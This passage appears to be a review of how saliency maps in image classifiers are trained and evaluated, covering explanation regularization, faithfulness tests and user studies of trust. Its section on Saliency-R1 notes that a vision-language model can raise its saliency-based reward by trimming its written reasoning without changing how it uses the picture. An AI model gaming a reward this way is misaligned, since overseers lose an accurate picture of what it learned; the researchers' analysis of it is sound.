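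The training achieved its immediate aim of raising alignment on new photographs. The rise is weak evidence about what the network uses, because Fel and colleagues measured alignment with the same kind of gradient map that they had trained to look human. The gain in accuracy is also inconclusive, because part of the transformer's gain may come from the training recipe. Fel and colleagues checked that the recipe without the harmonizer matched the published accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16, but they don't mention such a check for the transformer.

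Their test with partly hidden animals, which doesn't use gradient maps, is more informative. The harmonized networks, especially the transformer, behaved more like people, although the loss contained no term for this. So the training changed the networks' behaviour as well as their maps. But the test measures how well a network can use human-chosen features when little else is visible, so the network may still rely on the background when it sees the whole photograph.

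### When accuracy and overlap separate

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found little support in chest X-rays for the idea that training a network to correct its saliency maps also corrects its failures on new data. They had set out to confirm this idea, which would follow if the failures came from using the wrong parts of the image.

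The experiments used datasets with a shortcut that reversed between training and testing. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital collection and 10% from another, and the test set had the opposite proportions. The pneumonia datasets instead used the direction from which the X-ray was taken as the shortcut. A network that learned to recognise the collection or the direction would do well in training and badly on the test.

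They compared ordinary training with several alternatives:

- GradMask penalizes gradients outside the marked region, much like the method of Ross and colleagues, but uses the difference between the scores for the two labels.
- ActDiff compares the network's internal responses to an X-ray with its responses to a copy whose pixels outside the region are shuffled. It penalizes the difference, so it discourages the network from using the outside at all, whatever its maps look like.
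- Masked training shows the network only the shuffled copies, then tests it on normal X-rays.

The table gives the AUC for ranking sick patients above healthy ones (0.5 is chance) and the overlap (IoU) between the input-gradient map and the marked region. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Training | Heart, shortcut: AUC | IoU | Heart, no shortcut: AUC | IoU | Pneumonia, shortcut: AUC | IoU |
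|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

In the heart data without a shortcut, GradMask raised the overlap between maps and human regions from 0.48 to 0.55, but AUC, which measures how well the network ranks patients, barely changed. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly, so someone who judged the networks by their maps would have missed the improvement.

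GradMask changed the pneumonia model, though not enough to make it useful. Viviano and colleagues count the result as a failure despite the better maps, because an AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. But the ordinary network's AUC was 0.20, far worse than guessing, which means it was following the reversed shortcut. The rise to 0.49 suggests that GradMask largely stopped this without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

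Ross and colleagues' penalty worked well on the digits with grey squares but didn't help on either kind of X-ray. A grey square has a known location, so the penalty can cover it exactly. A hospital's equipment or the direction of the X-ray can affect the whole image, including the lungs, so the network may find the shortcut inside the marked region. The strength of the penalty could also matter. Viviano and colleagues tried values of λ₁ up to 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. These values aren't directly comparable, however, because the images and networks were so different.

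The marked regions weren't equally good either. For pneumonia, they were boxes around the signs of disease. For enlarged hearts, Viviano and colleagues used a circle that only excluded the edges of the image, where earlier networks had seemed to rely on the patient's shoulder. High overlap with that circle doesn't mean a network was using the heart.

In their artificial data, each picture contained one or two crosses, whose number determined the label, and a box whose position gave the label away in training but was reversed in testing. With masked training, the network never saw the box in its usual form and learned to count crosses. Yet its maps marked the box in the test pictures. An observer would have concluded from the maps that the network relied on the box, although it did well on pictures where relying on the box would have led to the wrong answer.

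Across all the artificial pictures, greater overlap went with higher accuracy. Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship across the X-rays with shortcuts, and they came to doubt that saliency maps can diagnose whether a network has learned a shortcut. They used small datasets with large artificial shifts, so the relationship may be stronger elsewhere. The maps may also be partly inaccurate, and a faithful map of the improved pneumonia network might have overlapped more with the boxes. In either case, someone who has only the maps may be unable to tell whether the network relies on a shortcut.

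### Brain tumours in 2026

The methods of Ross, Fel and Viviano's teams mostly start from a region that someone has marked. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied contrastive Grad-CAM consistency (CGC), which doesn't use marked regions in training. It is based on the idea that if you flip a picture, its map should flip too.

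For each brain scan x, the method applies a random crop and flip T. It then compares the transformed map of the original scan, T(S(x)), with the map of the transformed scan, S(T(x)):

L = −log [exp(sim(T(S(x)), S(T(x))) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(T(S(x)), S(Tⱼ(xⱼ))) / τ)]

Here sim measures how similar two maps are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the scans in the training batch, including x. The loss is small when the two maps of the same scan resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other scans. Training adds a quarter of this loss to the usual cross-entropy. Nothing in the formula refers to the tumour, so maps that consistently marked a spurious feature could also give a low loss.

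Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour, with and without this loss. The dataset has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. They split the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, keeping each patient's slices together.

| | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.63 | 94.87 |
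| Pointing game (%) | 27.24 | 36.02 |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour (%) | 11.17 | 18.01 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF (iterative removal of features) is a perturbation test that divides the picture into regions, here 70, and removes them in the order the map ranks them. The IROF score didn't change, while the insertion score improved and the deletion score got worse. Akter and colleagues conclude that the maps agree better with the tumour outlines but haven't become more faithful in general.

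The changes in insertion and deletion provide little information. Both scores rose by 0.05, which is less than the variation between the five groups of patients. The scores also come from two different networks, and insertion minus deletion is 0.37 for both. Greater confidence alone could raise both scores in this way, without any change in how well the maps rank the evidence.

The results also varied by tumour type. For meningiomas, insertion got worse, from 0.96 to 0.90, and deletion improved, from 0.69 to 0.41, the reverse of what happened on average.

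None of these tests directly measures whether the network now relies more on the tumour. Perturbation tests measure how well a map fits its own network. If the maps were about as faithful after the training as before, the higher localization scores could mean that the network had come to rely more on the tumour and the maps correctly reflected this, but the maps could also have shifted towards the tumour for some other reason. Covering the tumours and comparing how far each network's accuracy fell would test reliance more directly, although the shape of the covered area might itself reveal the tumour type.

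High accuracy on these scans may not depend on the tumour. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) classified tumour types with high accuracy without any information about the tumour itself. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) They propose that the clue comes from which slices radiologists chose to include. Different tumours tend to appear in different places, so the anatomy visible in a slice may suggest the type.

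The results for pituitary tumours fit this explanation. Both networks classified more than 94% of them correctly, yet their pointing game scores were 7.13% with ordinary training and 12.67% with CGC. The pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain, and a slice through that area looks different from one higher up even if the tumour is hidden. A network could therefore recognise the tumour type from the surroundings, and a faithful map would miss the tumour.

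The low scores could also come from the maps. Grad-CAM's grid has only 12 by 12 cells for scans of this size, so the map's highest point could easily fall beside a small tumour. Akter and colleagues say their results don't establish whether the network used anything outside the tumours. They also note that the random crops, which could keep as little as 8% of a picture, may have removed important anatomy. A crop that left out the tumour but kept the tumour's label would encourage a network to use the surroundings.

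The study covers one dataset, one network design, one attribution method and one random seed. Akter and colleagues didn't measure whether the maps became more consistent under flips and crops, which was the aim of the training, but they show a few examples where the maps seem to have done so.

### Rewarding a vision-language model for its maps

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, applied the idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about a picture. They began with Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, and trained it on 272,881 examples of written reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning on 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the picture needed for the answer. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and the training made the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward was

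reward = accuracy + format + share of saliency inside the box

Accuracy and format each earn a reward of 0 or 1. The saliency map adds up how much each part of the picture directly raises the scores of the answer's words, by way of the words in the reasoning. Gong and colleagues chose this map partly because it takes little compute during training, and they acknowledge that it may not be the most faithful one available.

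| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Share inside the box (%) | Pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.26 | 24.49 |
| Same training without the saliency reward | 25.32 | 32.58 |
| Full training | 30.08 | 38.63 |

Training without the saliency reward produced more than half of the improvement on each measure, so other parts of the training must also have moved the maps towards the boxes. The saliency reward raised average accuracy across nine benchmarks by 1.5 percentage points. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, SalBench, which tests whether models can find the odd one out.

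The model can also improve its maps, and so its reward, without using the picture differently. The map depends on the words in the response, so leaving out irrelevant sentences can remove saliency from irrelevant parts of the picture. Gong and colleagues observed that the model's reasoning became more concise, and they regard the earlier repetitive text as a cause of the more scattered maps.

They therefore also tested how much the model relied on the picture without using its maps. They added random noise to either the foreground, presumably the inside of the box, or the background, and recorded how often the model still answered correctly. The table lists their figures as one foreground and one background result for each noise level, because stronger noise lowers accuracy only under that interpretation.

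| Accuracy (%) | Original model | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 70.8 | 74.4 |
| Weaker noise on the foreground | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| Weaker noise on the background | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| Stronger noise on the foreground | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| Stronger noise on the background | 55.4 | 59.0 |

With weaker noise on the foreground, the original model lost 10.0 points and the trained model lost 16.4. With stronger noise, the original lost 20.3 points and the trained model lost 25.5. The trained model therefore seems to depend more on the marked region than the original.

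The drop in accuracy when the foreground is noisy is stronger evidence that the model changed than the higher pointing score is, because training rewarded the model directly for its maps but never for this drop. A flaw in the attribution method could raise the pointing score, but it couldn't affect the noise test, which uses only the model's answers. However, noisy pictures are unusual, and the trained model may just have become more sensitive to noise where it has to read fine detail.

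In Gong and colleagues' figures, background noise hurt the trained model at least as much as the original, although they state that it hurt the trained model less. With weaker noise, the trained model lost 8.0 points and the original lost 6.9. With stronger noise, both lost 15.4. Training apparently made the model use the marked region more without making it use the background less, so a faithful map might still have to mark both.

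The noise test also doesn't show that the saliency reward caused the change. It compares the fully trained model with the original, and the two also differ in the written examples and the reward for correct answers used in training. Running the test on the version trained without the saliency reward would separate that reward's effect from the others.

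## When is agreement with people worth measuring?

Localization scores can't establish that a map is faithful, but researchers also compute them for other reasons. Some want maps that a doctor can understand, and others want to find the pictures in which a network departs from human reasoning. Whether agreement with people is worth measuring may depend on the purpose.

### Keeping people out of tests of faithfulness

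Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful, they say, wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out human gold labels, the correct answers that annotators supply, because an explanation should work as well for a wrong prediction as for a right one. An annotator's box around the dog shows what a model should use, so it doesn't help us judge the network's map when the network answers "tennis ball".

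This rule doesn't count against experiments with planted features, because the experimenters determine what the network uses by changing the picture rather than by asking people what should matter.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform with an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users make better decisions because answers with highlighted commas look suspicious, yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

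They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input than demand perfection. Any explanation simplifies the model, so critics will always find inputs on which the explanation is wrong.

### Plausible when right, odd when wrong

*The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023), a position paper without experiments, argues that plausibility is the wrong goal even for users. Among people, a sensible explanation usually goes with a sensible decision, and users assume the same of models. If developers make even the maps for wrong predictions look sensible, users will either accept the errors or notice the contradiction and lose trust. Jin and colleagues therefore want plausibility to be high when the model is right and low when it is wrong.

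Average plausibility can mislead. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of pictures, and a user accepts its label whenever the map looks plausible and rejects it otherwise.

| | Plausible when right | Plausible when wrong | Plausible overall | User decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Method B | 90% | 30% | 78% | 86% |

Method A's maps are more plausible, but its user would do better to ignore them and accept every label, since 80% of the labels are correct.

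The imaginary system that highlights punctuation would meet this standard perfectly. Jin and colleagues avoid that result by also requiring faithfulness, but the two requirements can conflict. A network that mistakes a pomeranian for another small breed may well have relied on the dog's face. A faithful map would then mark the face and look plausible, although the label is wrong. An attribution method could make the map look implausible only by misrepresenting what the model used.

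Jin and colleagues still see a use for human-marked regions. Trials with users are slow and expensive, so developers could first compute whether low overlap between a map and those regions correlates with wrong predictions or known biases. The researchers reject overlap as a goal in itself because nobody asks for an explanation merely to learn where the object is.

### Maps that people can follow

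Another reason to value plausible maps is that people can understand them. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a list of all the network's weights would be completely faithful but useless. A simpler account may help more, even if it loses some accuracy, though they add that it may also mislead.

A map can be easy to read without being what people expect. For example, a single bright spot on a tennis ball is clear even if people expected the map to highlight something else. Jin and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they ask for explanations in human "language" but not necessarily in people's own "words".

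A saliency map also leaves much of the explanation to the reader. In one example, a map of a brain scan connects a bright region directly to a tumour grade. The doctor has to add that the region shows enhancement (brightening after an injection of contrast agent) and that enhancement suggests a high-grade tumour. Doctors can add these steps when the map marks something familiar, but not when it marks healthy-looking tissue, even if the network has found a real and unknown connection.

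This may explain why the neurosurgeons studied by Jin and colleagues preferred a map that missed some relevant features to one that added unexpected features. They wanted to avoid the confusion of interpreting the additions. Jin and colleagues don't say how many doctors this finding is based on, but studies of this kind can be very small. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), surveyed six neurosurgeons and interviewed two of them.

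The preference is wrong for catching spurious features, though it is understandable in a busy clinic. A faithful map would show a spurious feature, such as a smudge on a slide or a tennis ball, as this kind of unexpected addition.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, makes this worse. Jin and colleagues mention it as a risk when readers have to complete the explanation themselves. If a coarse Grad-CAM map covers both the pomeranian's chin and the ball beneath it, someone who expects the network to use the face will probably think the map highlights the face.

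### Looking for departures from human reasoning

*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) uses agreement with people to audit models. Developers usually draw conclusions from a few maps, so they can easily miss a pattern or pick unrepresentative examples. Overlap scores let developers sort thousands of pictures and inspect the unusual ones.

Besides intersection over union (IoU), Boggust and colleagues compute the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the human-marked region and the share of that region that the map highlights. They combine these scores with whether the prediction was correct. Their examples use a ResNet50 and LIME maps.

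| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Map and region nearly coincide | The model seems to use what people use | A truck clearing snow, labelled "pickup" |
| Map lies inside the region | A dog's face is enough | A patch of black and white spots leads to "dalmatian" |
| Map covers the region and more | A cab and the street | A keyboard and a person's lap lead to "laptop" |
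| No overlap | Train tracks around a locomotive | Snow leads to "arctic fox" |

Boggust and colleagues tried the approach with a dermatologist and a machine-learning researcher. It revealed reasons to doubt a model that these users had missed when inspecting maps by hand.

They call the faithfulness of attribution methods an "orthogonal issue", because even a perfect method would explain only one picture at a time. Pictures would therefore still need sorting, but what the sorted pictures mean depends on whether the method is faithful. The train tracks are evidence about the network only if LIME marked them because the network used them.

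To see how much depends on this, suppose a network relies on something outside the human-marked region in 5% of pictures. Let t be the chance that the map falls outside the region in those pictures, and u the chance that it does so in the other 95%. Then

share of flagged pictures with a real departure = 0.05t / (0.05t + 0.95u)

The table applies this to three made-up methods.

| Method | t | u | Flagged pictures with a real departure | Unflagged pictures with a hidden departure |
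|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.80 | 0.02 | 68% | 1.1% |
| Noisy | 0.80 | 0.30 | 12% | 1.5% |
| Drawn to objects | 0.20 | 0.02 | 34% | 4.1% |

Seven out of eight flags from the noisy method are false alarms. A clean result from the method that is drawn to objects lowers the chance of a departure only from 5% to 4.1%. Yet this method would have the highest localization score of the three, at 97%, so developers who chose an auditing tool by that score would pick the one that misses the most problems.

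An auditor can tolerate some false alarms by treating each flag as a lead and covering the suspicious area to see whether the output changes. But this doesn't help with departures the maps miss.

Researchers can easily skip checking whether a map shows what the model uses. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) compares maps from a variant of Grad-CAM with tumour outlines and treats the overlap as a direct measure of how well "the model's internal focus" matches the tumour. It also reports how much three radiologists trusted the predictions and how clear they found the explanations. Neither measure tests whether the maps are faithful to the model.

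### Auditing whole networks

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan average the overlap over a whole dataset and report it next to accuracy. They trained one network on MNIST digits with a coloured square in the corner whose colour indicated the digit, and another on digits with randomly coloured squares. Both were at least 98% accurate when the colour indicated the digit. When the colours were random, the first network's accuracy fell to 46%, which confirmed that it relied on the square.

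The input-gradient maps clearly distinguished the two networks. Their highest point fell on the digit in 4.8% of pictures for the network that used the square, and in 69.9% for the other. The second network's maps peaked on neither the digit nor the square in about 30% of pictures. Flagging individual pictures because their maps peak away from the digit would therefore often be misleading, but the averages show which network used the square.

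The averages are harder to interpret when people could give several good explanations. Bang and colleagues trained a network to detect smiles on portraits in which smiling was correlated with black hair. It was 93.6% accurate on similarly biased test pictures and 66.2% accurate when hair colour no longer predicted smiling. Its Grad-CAM maps never peaked on the mouth. But the maps for a network trained on balanced pictures peaked there only 26.3% of the time, so an auditor might have worried about both networks.

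Three more networks, trained on balanced data, each reached an accuracy of 92% to 93%. Their maps peaked on the mouth in 84.0%, 0.2% and 39.0% of pictures. The second network's maps peaked mostly on the nose. Relying on hair colour would not have helped this network in training, yet its mouth score was about as low as the biased network's. A low score can show that a network differs from one human explanation, but the difference may be harmless.

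The attribution method also affects the scores. Across 195 ImageNet classifiers, the average IoU ranged from 0 to about 0.2 with input gradients. For the 150 with convolutional layers, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that maps can mislead, but argue that averaging makes up for one-off mistakes. However, averaging can't correct an error that a method makes in every picture.

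### Do localization scores predict how well people work with a classifier?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to judge whether a classifier's labels were correct. For each picture, participants saw the label a ResNet-34 chose and the model's confidence, and most participants also saw one kind of explanation. The 30 scored questions covered correct labels, ordinary mistakes and pictures altered to fool the classifier. About half the participants judged ImageNet pictures and the rest judged dog breeds.

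| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet (%) | Correct judgements, dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map from an object detector that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The object detector marks the most prominent object, so its maps contain no information about the classifier's decision. On ImageNet, the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly. All three seemed to help when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how common they were. People with maps then beat the classifier alone by about 6 to 8 percentage points, but roughly half of that gain came from seeing the confidence score. If a map that ignores the classifier helps about as much as Grad-CAM, people may be using the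 maps to look at the picture more carefully rather than to understand the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people were more accurate on pictures whose maps had higher localization scores. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for IoU and 0.15 for weakly supervised localization. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

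This comparison covers only pictures that the network labelled correctly, because the boxes mark the true object. It therefore measures whether a well-placed map helps people accept a right answer, but not what maps do when the answer is wrong, which Jin and colleagues would most want to know. Some pictures may also have had as few as two viewers per method, and the noise from so few viewers pulls a correlation towards zero. The localization scores were poor predictors in this experiment, but the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

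Nguyen and colleagues' observations about wrong answers support Jin's concern. On ImageNet, the maps often marked the main object whether or not the classifier was right. On the altered dog pictures, showing people an explanation tended to make them agree with wrong labels. The maps marked a broad area of the dog, which looked reasonable for almost any breed.

In a small follow-up, machine-learning researchers also did worse with the maps than with similar training pictures. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% of labels correctly, and the six who used the pictures judged 76.7% correctly.

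### Do maps help people predict a model?

Colin and colleagues instead asked people to predict the classifier's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Some saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, so the maps couldn't reveal the answer. A control group saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, computed without the classifier.

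The study recruited 1,150 people and kept about 240 for each of three tasks after screening. Each score below is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who studied without maps, so a score above 1 is an improvement.

| | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
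| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Conspicuous areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky-or-wolf classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. Grad-CAM maps helped people discover this, and in the first test their accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 55.7% for people without maps. The maps were useful here because they differed from what people would mark. Colin and colleagues didn't compute localization scores, but a map of the snow would have counted as a miss against a box around the animal.

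The control maps didn't help in this task, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment a map that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. This may be because people can check the label "wolf" by looking at the animal and using their own knowledge, but they have to learn something about a classifier that uses snow to predict its output.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of the image the classifier uses, such as the ears, but not what matters about that part, such as its shape, size or colour. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

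Faithfulness scores didn't predict usefulness any better. Some of the methods that did best on the deletion test were among the least useful to people. The deletion test has its own faults, but even a perfectly faithful map could fail to help people with the foxes if knowing where the evidence was wasn't enough to predict the answer.

### Trust in wrong predictions

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how different kinds of explanations affect trust. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones only to some extent.

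*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average trust rating was 7.3 for an AI without explanations, 8.8 for one with explanations, and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. Higher trust is an improvement only if the AI's suggestions are reliable, and one participant's poor performance and written comments suggested that their trust was misplaced.

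Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about explanations that used text, images or both. The physicians preferred a box around the finding together with a written report. Across all explanation types, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses. This figure is worrying, but to learn how much of the trust came from the explanations, we would need to know how many physicians trust the same false diagnoses without them.

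Written explanations can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that users judged correct. Explanations written by a language model led users to accept more answers. False trust was lowest when users saw arguments both for and against an answer. A saliency map usually marks only the evidence for a label and leaves out the evidence against it.

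These results fit the prediction that convincing explanations encourage people to accept errors, but they don't isolate the effect of a plausible map. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis with different maps, some marking an area where they would expect disease and others an area where they wouldn't.

### Fitting the test to the question

People may also disagree with a map because they are answering a different question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (AAAI, March 2026) proposes choosing the evaluation to suit what the user wants to know. "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?" may each call for a different map. Fur texture could help distinguish two breeds but be irrelevant to distinguishing a dog from a cat.

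The proposal includes four new perturbation tests. For the question "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", one of them blacks out the highest-ranked pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the picture, and measures

score = area under [f(shih-tzu) − f(husky)]

Here f is the probability the classifier gives each breed. If a map is good, deleting the parts of the image it ranks highest should quickly remove the husky's lead. The ordinary deletion test doesn't check this.

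In experiments with four classifiers, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* found higher scores for questions about groups such as "car" than for those about single classes, and concluded that group explanations are easier. But the tests use different formulas, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable. The tests also measure only faithfulness, so user studies are needed to find out whether such maps help people.

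The region a person marks also depends on the question. Someone might reasonably outline the whole animal to answer "Why dog?", but would probably mark the eyes or the coat to explain why it is a husky and not a shih-tzu. Comparing a map for one question with a region drawn for another measures the difference between the questions as well as any difference between people and the network.

### Chest X-rays

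A doctor may use a saliency map on a chest X-ray to find the disease or to judge whether the classifier has good grounds for its diagnosis. These two purposes are easy to confuse. Localization scores are suitable for the first purpose, whatever the classifier relied on.

In 2022, radiologists and computer scientists published a benchmark based on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the signs of ten conditions in the test images. Three others independently outlined the same conditions to provide a human standard for comparison with the maps. The researchers tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion.

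All seven did worse than the human standard overall. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its average IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its score in a version of the pointing game was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower. Its IoU was higher than the radiologists' for two conditions, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The radiologists' best average IoU was only 0.72, for enlarged hearts, so expecting a perfect score would have been unreasonable.

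A doctor who relied on these maps to find a small lesion would often look in the wrong place. But the results don't show what the classifiers used. A map could score badly because it faithfully showed that a classifier relied on a hospital marker, or because it failed to show that a classifier relied on the lesion. The researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right, or whether both are.

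Some of their evidence suggests that the mismatch comes from the maps. Grad-CAM's coarse grid, here stretched to about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, can't follow small or irregular shapes, and IoU was lower for small and elongated signs of disease. But classifiers can also rely on shortcuts, as DeGrave and colleagues found with COVID-19 X-rays, and they may be most likely to do so when the sign of disease is small.

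The maps also overlapped more with the outlines when the classifier was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285, but the researchers blanked out the map whenever the predicted probability fell below a cutoff, so low confidence automatically produced zero overlap. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the maps do what Jin and colleagues want, which is to be plausible for good predictions and implausible for bad ones. When the researchers looked only at correctly detected disease and used the pointing game, they found a positive relationship for only four of the ten conditions.

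The classifier recognised X-rays with support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well (AUC 0.969), but the highest point of its Grad-CAM map fell on a device only 35.5% of the time. It may have recognised the devices even though the maps peaked in the wrong place, or it may have recognised something else about patients who have them.
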